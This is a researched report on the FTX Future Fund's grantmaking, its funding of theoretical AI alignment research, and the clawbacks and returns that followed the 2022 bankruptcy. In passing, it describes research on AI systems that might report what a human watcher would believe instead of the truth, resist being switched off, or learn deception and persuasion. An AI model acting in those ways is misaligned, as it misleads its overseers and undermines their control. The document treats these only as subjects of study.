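# The collapse of the FTX Future Fund and its effect on funding for theoretical AI alignment research

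## What was the FTX Future Fund, and who else paid for alignment theory in 2022?

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that in 2022 supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, through grants and investments. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund gave or promised more than $160 million, part of it for research on AI alignment, and stopped that November when FTX went bankrupt. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that the fund's staff had resigned over possible deception or dishonesty.

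### Alignment theory and the people who do it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The problem arises because training rewards behaviour that people can measure, which is often only a stand-in for what they want. In much alignment work, researchers experiment on new or existing models to test how they behave or what goes on inside them. Theoretical alignment research relies mainly on mathematics and conceptual analysis, with little or no experiment on trained models. It usually concerns systems more capable than those now available for testing.

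One example is eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out in late 2021. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks right after the diamond is gone. The system's internal model might register the theft, and its owners want to train it to report this. But they can reward only answers they judge correct. A system that reports what its internal model registers can therefore earn the same reward throughout training as one that predicts what a human watching the screen would believe. Theorists look for a training method that reliably produces the first kind of system, or for a counterexample that defeats a proposed method, and they can do either on paper.

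The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy bases her learning-theoretic agenda on learning theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with proving how well an algorithm can perform given limited data. She aims to define agents and goals precisely enough to prove that, under stated assumptions, a learning system will serve its user. Agent foundations, a line of work long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, is more conceptual. Researchers in this area study how an agent should reason and decide when it is part of the world it reasons about, and whether anyone can specify a goal that gives an agent no reason to resist being switched off.

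Theoretical alignment research needs little equipment, so its main cost is the researcher's living expenses. It produces nothing to sell, and few university departments treated it as their field in 2022. Many theorists therefore worked as independent researchers, who live on a personal grant or stipend and have no post at a laboratory, university or institute.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes mostly small grants from donations. *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) lists $50,000 for six months of general research by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, and $45,000 for another person to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. Wentworth's grant was so open-ended that the LTFF's managers doubted whether a charity could pay for all of it, and they passed it to a private donor. *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund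 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) records $100,000 for Kosoy, which was half of a two-year stipend, with MIRI paying the other half.

The same report shows how hard such work is to judge. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Kosoy's grant, had engaged little with the mathematics and had found nobody who could explain it fairly simply, so he relied on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. He also disagreed quite strongly with the direction of research by Alexander Turner, who had proved theorems about when AI systems would seek power, but still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years. A funder in this position is betting on a person, often on the word of other people in the field, which makes personal knowledge of the field valuable. It also makes the researcher's funding insecure, because someone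 with a six-month stipend has to find the next one almost at once, and only a handful of funders can understand the application.

### The Future Fund's money and plans

The fund opened on 28 February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) promised to give out at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle give out up to $1 billion. Besides Bankman-Fried, they named Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as major contributors. All three were senior staff at FTX or at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, so the failure of one group of companies could remove every major contributor at once.

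The fund launched with a team of four. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had come from the funder Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, a philosopher, had co-founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. The other two were Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit had joined by June. The fund had no programme officers, the specialists who choose grants in a single field at most large foundations. Its interests ranged from AI and pandemics to economic growth and space governance.

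The team wanted to test grantmaking methods that could grow very large without much staff time, rather than rely on specialists. In the first months, they tried an open call for applications and a regranting programme, and they planned to add prizes and recruit founders for new projects. They were especially keen on projects that might one day spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Alignment theory does not fit that description, because it is limited by the number of people who can do it. The fund helped theorists mostly as a by-product of its methods, especially its willingness to pay individuals directly.

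### How a grant was made

By May 2022 some people in effective altruism worried that the fund was spending carelessly. Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, answered with an account of what happened before a typical grant went out:

1. A staff member or a regrantor recommended it.
2. A staff member screened it for red flags. Where needed, colleagues then discussed legal risks, publicity, interference with other funders and harm to the community.
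3. Technical experts reviewed it, if the subject called for them.
4. Another staff member endorsed it.
5. Someone reviewed it independently and gave final approval.

More than a dozen outside advisers helped, many of them from Open Philanthropy. In replies below the post, Beckstead said that the team made rough cost-effectiveness calculations mainly when its members disagreed about a large grant or a whole area. More often, they considered whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete the plan was and how fast the budget could sensibly grow.

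The three channels differed in who found the projects and how closely staff reviewed them. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in the fund's first four months.

| Channel | Who found the project | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | The applicant | 69 | about $26 million | about $380,000 |
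| Regranting | A regrantor or grant recommender | 168 | about $31 million | about $185,000 |
| Staff-led | The fund's staff | 25 | about $73 million | about $2.9 million |

**The open call** ran for three weeks, until 21 March, and drew more than 1,700 applications. Two people reviewed each one, and most of those that won funding also went to two or more subject experts. The first reviewers gave 20% of applications a score of six or more out of ten, and the fund supported 18% of that group. Those made up roughly 61 of the 69 grants, so a proposal that scored lower had very little chance. That is a hard test for dense mathematics, though proposals within the fund's areas of interest did much better than the overall 4%. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, won a grant to work on alignment theory, which the team singled out as a project they might not otherwise have considered.

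The fund answered most applicants within about two weeks, though about 12% of applications took longer. It gave no reasons for rejections. In the discussion of Beckstead's post, Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, objected that it was hard to reconcile the fund's view that nobody could give useful feedback on thousands of applications with its view that reviewing them in two weeks was a sound way to allocate $100 million or more. Beckstead replied that the open call had paid out considerably less than $100 million, that larger and more complex grants took longer than two weeks, and that detailed feedback would significantly reduce the year's output. His reply answers the objection about scale but doesn't show how good the quick decisions were, and the fund closed before anyone could compare results.

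Through **regranting**, the Future Fund gave outside people, called regrantors, budgets to make grants of their choice. Manifund, a platform that later ran a similar programme, credits the fund with pioneering the model. According to the fund's own account, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, a first group of 21 people tested it with budgets that typically started at $250,000. In early April the fund expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, most of them towards the lower end. It set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Several dozen others, called grant recommenders, had no budget but could submit proposals through a short form, and the fund gave them some deference.

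A regrantor found the person or project, worked out the terms and submitted a recommendation. Staff approved recommendations by default, screening them mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. They typically gave approval within 72 hours and then arranged payment. Regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest, though staff could reject a grant because of one. Organisations that already had support from the usual funders were less likely to be approved, because the programme was meant to find new things to fund. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of that pay depended on whether fund staff later backed the projects the regrantors had started. It also topped up the budgets of regrantors who had spent them well.

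The speed could matter a good deal. In one case, a regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by a law student who had a pending offer from a law firm. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and the student chose biosecurity research. By comparison, the LTFF's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, according to Bergal and colleagues, although the 72 hours exclude any time the regrantor had already spent.

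Regranting was probably the most suitable of the three channels for independent researchers. Of the 168 regrants that Beckstead and colleagues reported in June, 110 were for less than $50,000, about the size of a stipend for several months. More than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 went to university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. A regrantor who knew the field could also vouch for work that a general reader could not assess. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had used up their whole budgets. The fund kept the list of regrantors private, and after the open call closed, a theorist without connections to a regrantor had few ways to get funding from it.

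The team liked regranting best of everything they had tried. They thought they would not have heard of most of the opportunities by default, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, not counting the regrantors' own time. They also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving special weight to the regrantor's judgement. If so, regranting helped mainly by finding projects the fund would already have been willing to support. The team was judging its own programme after a few months, before most of the projects had produced anything.

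**Staff-led grants** began when staff came across a project they thought was a good idea. They put it through the ordinary review, without needing an application round or a regrantor. This channel made the fewest grants but gave out more than half the money, mostly in large sums to organisations. The team expected the best of these projects to find funding elsewhere anyway, and saw this grantmaking as a continuation of Beckstead's work at Open Philanthropy.

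### The other funders in mid-2022

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It often made large, multi-year grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites one of $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Such grants suited established groups that could hire staff and plan ahead.

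The LTFF, which had no connection with the Future Fund despite the similar name, was the more natural place for an individual to apply. It belongs to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds within effective altruism, and a small committee of fund managers evaluates its applications. In its last grant cycle of 2021, the LTFF paid about $2.1 million to 34 grantees, an average of roughly $61,000. Applications rose from 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues.

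The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for a few wealthy donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names two other donors for the round in the second half of 2021, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation. Six recommenders took part. Recommenders estimate how much good a further dollar would do for an applicant at each level of funding, and software uses these estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the money. The system tends to favour a project that at least one recommender is excited about over one that they all mildly like, which should help unusual research. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* says the organisers expected to distribute $8 million to $12 million in late 2021, and describes past grantees as charities and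 researchers with university affiliations. An independent researcher would therefore usually have needed a host organisation.

These sources overlapped. At the end of 2021 the LTFF received $2.58 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.42 million from an SFF round, together almost twice what it had paid out in its latest grant cycle. Bergal, its chair, expected to depend mainly on large funders from then on, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. A theorist who applied to all three was therefore seeking money that came largely from two fortunes, one belonging to Moskovitz and Tuna and the other to Tallinn. The Future Fund added a third large fortune, but its outlook was similar. When a reader asked what it would contribute, Beckstead answered that its work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's, and that the differences were its new ways of finding projects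 and the additional people it had to make grants.

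## How much of the Future Fund's money went to alignment theory?

Between about $1.8 million and $4.2 million of the Future Fund's known grants went to alignment theory, depending on how strictly one defines it. That is roughly 1% to 3% of the more than $160 million the fund committed before it closed. The true amount is probably somewhat higher, because the fund published only some of its regrants, and regrants were the most likely to reach a theorist working alone.

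### How much went to AI

In their June update, Beckstead and colleagues broke down the fund's first $132 million by subject. They classed 76 of the 262 grants and investments (29%) as artificial intelligence, and these came to about $20 million (15% of the money). AI received the most grants, but effective altruism (about $34 million) and biorisk and recovery from catastrophe (about $30 million) both received more money. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with $1 million in biorisk.

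| Channel | AI grants | AI money | AI's share of the channel's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 60 | about $11 million | 35% |
| Open call | 15 | about $5 million | 19% |
| Staff-led | 1 | about $5 million | 7% |

(The amounts add up to $21 million because of rounding.)

Regrantors thus did most of the fund's AI grantmaking. The staff gave out a lot of money directly but made only one AI grant. Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit on top of language models, received $5 million, nearly half of everything regrantors gave to AI. The other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000.

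By September the fund's commitments had passed $160 million, and Fortune (2022) gave the same round figure for its pledges when FTX collapsed. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a New York Times count of $30 million for the fund's AI safety money. If the newspaper defined the subject much as the fund did, about $10 million of the roughly $28 million committed after June went to AI. That would be more than a third, so the fund may have been moving towards AI when it stopped, but a few large grants could account for the whole change.

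The same article has a much larger figure of more than $530 million, given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which develops large AI models. Bankman-Fried led a $580 million funding round for the company, according to Fortune. The Anthropic stake was separate from the Future Fund, so it does not count towards the fund's spending on alignment theory.

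### Many small grants, little money

Of the 262 grants, 119 (45%) were for less than $50,000, and together they came to about $2 million, or 1.5% of the money. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more came to about $109 million, or 83%. All but nine of the grants under $50,000 were regrants, and six of those nine came from the open call.

This matters for theory because a theorist's stipend usually falls in the smallest group. As of late July 2022, the fund's public lists of grants and regrants included $37,500 for Thomas Kwa to do three months of AI safety research, $50,000 for David Xu to do six months, and $28,500 for Aaron Scher to spend a summer on alignment research in Berkeley. The largest theory grant on the lists, $1.5 million to Cornell University, would have paid for 30 grants of Xu's size. Another funder could have covered all 119 small grants for about as much as the Future Fund gave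 Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, in one grant.

On those lists, six people received $50,000 or less each for their own AI safety research, a total of about $233,000. University researchers received about $4 million for work on AI through seven grants. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a news report, university-linked research projects received more than $13 million across all the fund's subjects, and at least 20 researchers at top universities received over $100,000 each.

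A dollar estimate therefore mostly measures what happened to a few professors and organisations, and it can stay almost unchanged while dozens of people gain or lose their income.

### Which grants were for theory?

The public lists give each grant's recipient and amount, with a sentence or two on its purpose. In late July they had 112 entries, and 33 of these, worth $12.7 million, were mainly about AI. The lists omitted the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) confirms a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent. Including ARC's, the 34 known AI grants total just under $14 million.

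A few entries are borderline. For example, the Federation of American Scientists received $1 million for work on high-skilled immigration and AI policy, and EffiSciences received $135,000 to promote research on AI safety, biosecurity and climate change among French students and academics. Neither is in the 34, and adding both would lower theory's share by one or two percentage points.

Under a strict definition, a grant counts as theory only if its stated purpose was theoretical alignment work or a problem within that field. A broad definition adds mixed grants, which supported alignment or AI safety research without specifying a method and so could have paid for some theory. Both definitions exclude experiments on trained models, machine-learning contests, forecasting, governance, introductory teaching and outreach.

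| Grant | Amount | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell University, mathematics department | $1,500,000 | Theory |
| ALTER, salary for a mathematician | $200,000 | Theory |
| Contest on eliciting latent knowledge | $100,000 | Theory |
| ARC | $1,250,000 | Mixed |
| ALTER, wider programme | $320,000 | Mixed |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Mixed |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Mixed |
| Claudia Shi, Columbia University | $100,000 | Mixed |
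| Summer residency in Berkeley | $60,000 | Mixed |
| David Xu | $50,000 | Mixed |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | Mixed |
| Aaron Scher | $28,500 | Mixed |
| Kris Shrishak | $28,000 | Mixed |
| Ought | $5,000,000 | Other |
| 20 remaining AI grants | about $4,826,000 | Other |

The three theory grants total $1.8 million. Cornell received 83% of that in a grant covering Lionel Levine, his students and his collaborators. The strict estimate therefore depends heavily on one open-call decision.

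The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) received two grants. A regrantor gave it $200,000, or roughly $67,000 to $133,000 a year, to employ a mathematician for 1.5 to 3 years on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which is theory by any definition. The other grant, of $320,000, supported ALTER's wider programme, which included conferences and grants to find academics who could work on AI safety, but also policy work on biological risks.

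The $100,000 contest invited high school and college students at the Prometheus Science Bowl to work on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's guarded-diamond problem. The subject is clearly theoretical, but a student contest may do more to recruit researchers than to advance the research. Excluding the contest would reduce the strict total to $1.7 million.

None of the three is a personal stipend, so on the strict definition the fund's known grants to independent theorists total zero. The true total is almost certainly higher, but the estimate depends heavily on brief public descriptions. The entries for Kwa and Xu mention only research on AI safety, which could mean proofs or experiments.

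**Mixed grants** add about $2.36 million, more than half of which went to ARC. ARC had become known for theory, but it also built up a team that tested trained models, and it did not specify what the FTX money was for. If all of ARC's money went to theory, the strict total would rise to $3.05 million. No other doubtful case in this group would change the total nearly as much.

AI Safety Camp, which brings people together to do research under a mentor, would have used its grant for part of its two directors' salaries and the costs of a physical camp. AI Safety Support ran coaching, events and training programmes for alignment researchers. Some of the people the two organisations helped would have been theorists, but most of this money went to staff and logistics. Shi's grant was for research assistants to help with a doctoral student's AI safety work over three years. Shrishak's grant was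 for studying how cryptography might apply to AI safety, work that could well be mathematical.

Evan Murphy, another independent researcher, had a stipend from the fund, but it does not appear in the late-July lists and neither total includes it. A stipend of the usual size would change the broad total by only about 1%.

**Other AI grants.** The grant to Ought is the one whose classification matters most. The fund's stated reason for it was partly about alignment. Ought wanted people to supervise the steps an AI system takes to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself, which might keep oversight workable when the answers become too hard for people to check. But Ought pursued this by building software with language models, which is applied work. Counting the grant as theory would raise the broad share of known AI money from 30% to about 65%.

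Four university projects also did alignment research, but planned to do it largely through algorithms and experiments:

- Anca Dragan at Berkeley received $800,000 to develop interactive algorithms that help AI systems learn human values in a way that carries over to new situations.
- Sergey Levine, also at Berkeley, received $600,000 to study whether combining language models with a form of reinforcement learning could produce deception and persuasion.
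- Gabriel Recchia at Cambridge received $380,000 to train language models to find flaws in other models' arguments, and to test whether this helped people who were not experts to judge them.
- Daniel Brown at the University of Utah received $280,000 for ways to verify that a system's values match a person's, tested with user studies and experiments.

Together they received $2.06 million, slightly more than the strict total for theory. Dragan's and Brown's projects probably involved some mathematics, so the distinction between them and the theory grants is not exact.

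Another $485,000 went to four machine-learning competitions. In one, entrants had to work out whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under unknown conditions. In another, they looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Theorists may learn from the results, but entrants needed trained models.

Two of the remaining grants funded conceptual work that is not alignment research in the usual sense. Olle Häggström, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, received $380,000 for statistical arguments about existential risk, work on risks from AI, and outreach and policy. A group modelling how transformative AI might cause harm received $272,000. Both projects are more about how large the danger is and what might reduce it than about how to make a system pursue what its users intend. Including them would bring the broad total to about $4.8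 million.

### Theory's share of AI spending

The strict total is $1.8 million and the broad total is about $4.2 million. Their share of AI spending depends on which figure for AI spending one uses.

| AI spending used for comparison | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Known grants, $14 million | 13% | 30% |
| The fund's June total, about $20 million | 9% | 21% |
| The later press count, about $30 million | 6% | 14% |

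The bottom row is a low estimate because it counts every AI grant missing from the classification as unrelated to theory. The top row is accurate only if the missing grants resembled the known ones. Applying its percentages to the full $30 million would give about $3.9 million for theory on the strict definition and $8.9 million on the broad one. Reasonable ranges are therefore $2 million to $4 million for clearly theoretical work and $4 million to $9 million for all work that might have included some theory. The June row is the least reliable because ARC's grant may have come after the June count.

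These sums are modest for a fund of this size, and the staff's preferences may be part of the reason. In their review of the open call, the FTX Future Fund's staff complained that applications were often too vague or not action-oriented enough. They found first drafts and prototypes much more interesting than abstract descriptions of plans. Theorists can show earlier results but seldom have prototypes. The call also brought in fewer unfamiliar projects outside biosecurity than the staff had hoped.

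Even the strict total was large for the field, though. It was close to the $2.1 million that the LTFF paid out across all subjects in its last grant cycle of 2021.

### What the public lists leave out

The biggest gap in the fund's lists is in regrants. The fund had made 168 by mid-June, but its lists included only 46 in late July. About 20 of those 46 concerned AI, while the fund itself counted 60 AI regrants. The 40 or so missing AI regrants were worth roughly $3.5 million and may have included ARC's grant.

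The omitted grants seem to skew small. The smallest regrant on the list was $25,000, but the fund also described training and career-change grants starting at $1,450 and the student grants of at most $20,000. Small personal grants probably supported a good deal of theory, so the lists likely understate theory's share of the people funded more than its share of the money. Even if every missing AI regrant had gone to theory, which is very unlikely, the strict total would have been about $5.3 million in June, or roughly a quarter of the fund's AI spending.

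The single staff-led AI grant, of about $5 million, is also missing from the late-July lists. The Atlas Fellowship received that amount, but for scholarships for high school students, which fits another of the fund's categories. A $5 million theory grant would have been more than three times the size of Cornell's, so the missing grant was probably for something else. If it was for theory, it alone would overturn the estimate.

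The late-July lists contain 13 AI grants that were not regrants, worth $5.2 million in total, while the fund counted 15 AI grants from the open call, worth about $5 million. The two sets probably overlap almost completely, so the lists are unlikely to be missing a large theory grant from the open call.

Some money also reached theorists without being labelled as AI funding. The $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure helped to run LessWrong, where many alignment theorists publish and criticise each other's work, and to maintain an office for effective altruist organisations. It cannot be part of the fund's AI total, because the only staff-led grant in that category was for about $5 million. Counting all $2 million as support for theory would greatly overstate that support, but independent researchers in particular relied on some of what the grant funded.

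The late-July lists also omit any grants the fund approved from August onward, and the fund released no totals after September. All of these figures count money the fund had approved, including grants meant to cover several years of work, rather than money it had paid out. ARC had received its $1.25 million and still had most of it in November. Other grantees were waiting for money when the fund's staff resigned and, as ABI recounts, announced that they were unlikely to be able to honour their commitments.

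## What happened to grants that had been promised or already paid?

Most of the Future Fund's unpaid grants became nearly worthless within a few days in November 2022. Grantees who had already been paid faced a legal risk, because the new managers of the bankrupt companies could ask for the money back to pay FTX's creditors. The managers pursued several of the larger recipients, and the deadline for most new claims passed in November 2024.

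### The collapse of November 2022

In early November, investors learned that FTX had lent more than half of its $16 billion in customer deposits to its sister company Alameda Research. They tried to withdraw billions of dollars, and FTX stopped paying out, as Williams recounts in *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding*.

On Thursday 10 November the group's company in the Bahamas went into provisional liquidation, according to the *Twenty Eighth Affidavit of Kevin Cambridge* (2025). The Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter the same day, according to Reynolds. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) dates the announcement to 11 November, possibly because of time zones. The team wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind the fund, and that the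 fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 November. The filing covered 134 companies, apparently the whole group, according to *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), a post by Open Philanthropy's managing counsel. It was made under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which allows a business to reorganise under a court's supervision. John J. Ray III, who was famous for recovering money for the creditors of Enron and Nortel, became chief executive (Reevely, *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*, 2023). The companies' remaining assets, and anything Ray's team could recover, formed the bankruptcy estate, from which creditors would be paid.

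### Unpaid, partly paid and fully paid

Grantees who had received nothing stood to lose their whole grant at once. Some had already begun the work, including a doctoral student at Cambridge who was waiting for $158,000. Open Philanthropy soon invited people in this position to apply for help. Not every unpaid pledge was a loss, though. The fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research and data publisher, but the publisher's trustees had turned the money down after due diligence, its founder told Kahn (2022) in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*.

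Grantees who had been promised money but not paid had weak claims in the bankruptcy. A grantee with a binding agreement could file a claim as an unsecured creditor, meaning one with no right to any particular asset if the debtor fails to pay. But courts often refuse to enforce a promise of a gift, because the recipient gives nothing in exchange. A grantee who had left a job because of the promise might have had a better case. Even then, the U.S. Code's *Fraudulent transfers and obligations* allows an estate to cancel certain obligations as well as payments, so the estate could have tried to cancel the promise. Open Philanthropy's counsel also doubted that anything would be left for unsecured creditors, especially those who had never had deposits on the exchange.

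It was unclear which body owed the money. FTX declined to tell Howcroft whether the FTX Foundation was part of the bankruptcy. The estate's 2024 lawsuit against Lightcone Infrastructure also named the foundation as a defendant, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). This suggests the estate saw the foundation as a recipient of the companies' money rather than one of the bankrupt companies. If so, a grantee whom the foundation had promised money had a claim on a charity whose main donors had just failed.

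Grantees who had received part of their money could lose the rest and also have to repay what had arrived. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had received $1.6 million of a $5 million grant from Building a Stronger Future, a separate foundation run by Bankman-Fried and his brother. It expected further payments in April 2023 and April 2024. The foundation put those on hold, and ProPublica decided to return the first instalment, according to PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation*. A research group in the same position could easily have hired staff expecting all three payments.

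Those who had received everything could finish their projects, but they did not know whether they would have to pay for them later.

### How a clawback works

In a clawback, a bankruptcy estate uses the law to recover money the company paid out before it went bankrupt. The aim is to share the company's assets fairly among its creditors, including assets it gave away or used to pay favoured creditors shortly before it failed.

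Suppose the Future Fund had promised a researcher $90,000 in three equal payments. It made the first payment on 15 July 2022 and the second on 1 September, and the third was due in December. The third is an unpaid promise. Whether the first two can be recovered depends on how far back from 11 November 2022 each type of claim extends.

| Type of claim | Earliest payment covered | July payment | September payment |
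|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 13 August 2022 | Outside | Inside |
| Federal fraudulent transfer | 11 November 2020 | Inside | Inside |
| State fraudulent transfer | Usually 11 November 2018 | Inside | Inside |

**Preference claims** cover payments made in the 90 days before the filing and are meant to prevent a failing company from paying some creditors ahead of others. According to the Justice Department's *Avoidance Powers*, the payment must also have gone to a creditor, for an earlier debt, while the company was insolvent. If the grant was only a gift, the fund owed the researcher nothing, and a preference claim for the September payment looks weak. But if the researcher argued that the promise was binding in order to claim the December money, that argument would help the estate show that the September payment settled a debt.

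Open Philanthropy's counsel warned that the estate would probably ask people who had received money since about 11 August to repay some or all of it. One reader of the post had notes from a call with other lawyers, who apparently thought preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another reader pointed out that the two views were compatible, because a demand letter costs little to send even if the claim might fail.

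**Fraudulent transfer claims** were the greater danger to grantees. An estate can recover a payment from the previous two years if the company made it with intent to defraud creditors. It can also recover such a payment without proving intent if the company was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value in return. The recipient need not have known that anything was wrong. Gifts are especially exposed to the second kind of claim because the donor receives nothing that could help pay its debts.

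Readers of the counsel's post discussed whether charitable work might count as value. One suggested that the grants had improved FTX's reputation, which was presumably worth something to the company. Another replied that a bankruptcy court is concerned with restoring money to FTX, which research may not do even if it is valuable to the world. The second argument seems stronger for a grant, although a researcher could still argue that their work gave value to the foundation that paid them. The law protects some later recipients who gave value in good faith, so the foundation's place in the chain of payments might have mattered.

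Congress has partly protected charities from such claims. Some courts had let estates recover donations because the donor did not receive reasonably equivalent value in return, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 105-556* (1998). The resulting law protects donations of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, and larger ones consistent with the donor's past giving. But it covers only donations from natural persons and excludes transfers made with intent to defraud, as ABI explains. It therefore did not protect gifts from FTX's companies.

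State law often lets a bankruptcy estate recover payments from further back, commonly four years. This made little difference to Future Fund grantees, since all their grants were already within the federal two-year period. It could matter to charities that had taken money from Alameda in 2018 or 2019.

The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy filing, until November 2024, to sue to recover a grant. It could sue without first sending a demand letter, so a grantee who had heard nothing could not assume that the estate had decided against suing. People whom a grantee had paid out of a grant were also at some risk, because an estate can sometimes recover money from later recipients.

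### Organisations that gave money back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon decided to give up its $1.25 million. In a statement preserved by the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, ARC said that the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors" and that it intended to return it. ARC still had most of the grant, so it could do this without recovering money it had already spent. The decision removed about 30% of the $4.2 million in known Future Fund grants that might have supported alignment theory. Open Philanthropy's grant records, under *Alignment Research Center*, show a general-support grant to ARC of exactly $1.25 million that November. The two amounts may be connected, but the records do not link the grant to the FTX money.

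In December 2022 FTX announced a procedure for recipients to return money voluntarily. In *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, Open Philanthropy's counsel advised grantees to get a written release of claims in exchange, because the estate or someone else might otherwise demand the same money again. On 5 February 2023 FTX asked recipients of political donations and other payments to return them by the end of that month, and warned that it might sue those who did not. Its press release did not mention the Future Fund by name.

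The University of Toronto told Reevely that week that it was returning its full $492,119 grant, which was for a platform that collects researchers' forecasts of the effects of social programmes. Western University and the University of Ottawa, whose researchers had been awarded $150,000 and $250,000, did not say what they would do. Stanford University later promised to return the more than $5.5 million it had received from FTX companies and the foundation, mostly for pandemic research, as Blockworks reported in *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university researchers working on existential risk, returned all its FTX funds under a settlement.

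Among the universities, Cornell mattered most for alignment theory because of its $1.5 million grant. It did not respond when Howcroft asked about its FTX funding. Most of the Future Fund's spending on theory, strictly defined, survived the collapse if Cornell kept the money, but the loss was much larger if Cornell had received little of the grant by November or gave it back.

Large institutions could often return a grant from other money, but individuals faced a harder moral question. *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* considers $6,000 left over from its author's FTX grant and concludes that keeping it would be wrong because it came from theft. The money should go back to the victims through the estate, or to a good cause. A reader commented that a charity that returns $500,000 may end up roughly where it would have been without the gift, but someone who has already done the work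 and spent the pay has to find that money again. This seems a good reason to treat unspent grants differently from stipends that researchers had already lived on.

### Claims and settlements

As well as seeking voluntary returns, Ray's team asked the court on 25 October 2023 for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does AI safety research and supports other researchers in the field. FTX had sent it at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported that the payments ran from May to September, and that the estate said the centre had rejected its earlier requests for information. The estate sought documents about the payments to help it decide whether it had a claim worth bringing.

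The dates and the amount also fit the staff-led AI grant of about $5 million that is missing from the Future Fund's late-July lists. If that grant went to the Center for AI Safety, which is better known for experiments on trained models than for theory, the estimate of $1.8 million for clearly theoretical grants would not change.

**Effective Ventures** paid back much more. This pair of charities, one British and one American, housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and other projects. In *EV updates*, the charities announced that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid about $22.5 million of this, in a settlement that covered FTX gifts to several projects, including roughly $750,000 for the LTFF.

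All the money for the settlements either came originally from FTX or was used with its original donor's support, so projects could tell new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into separate legal entities, partly because the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralisation clearer. When many projects belong to one charity, a claim on one project's money can worry donors to the others.

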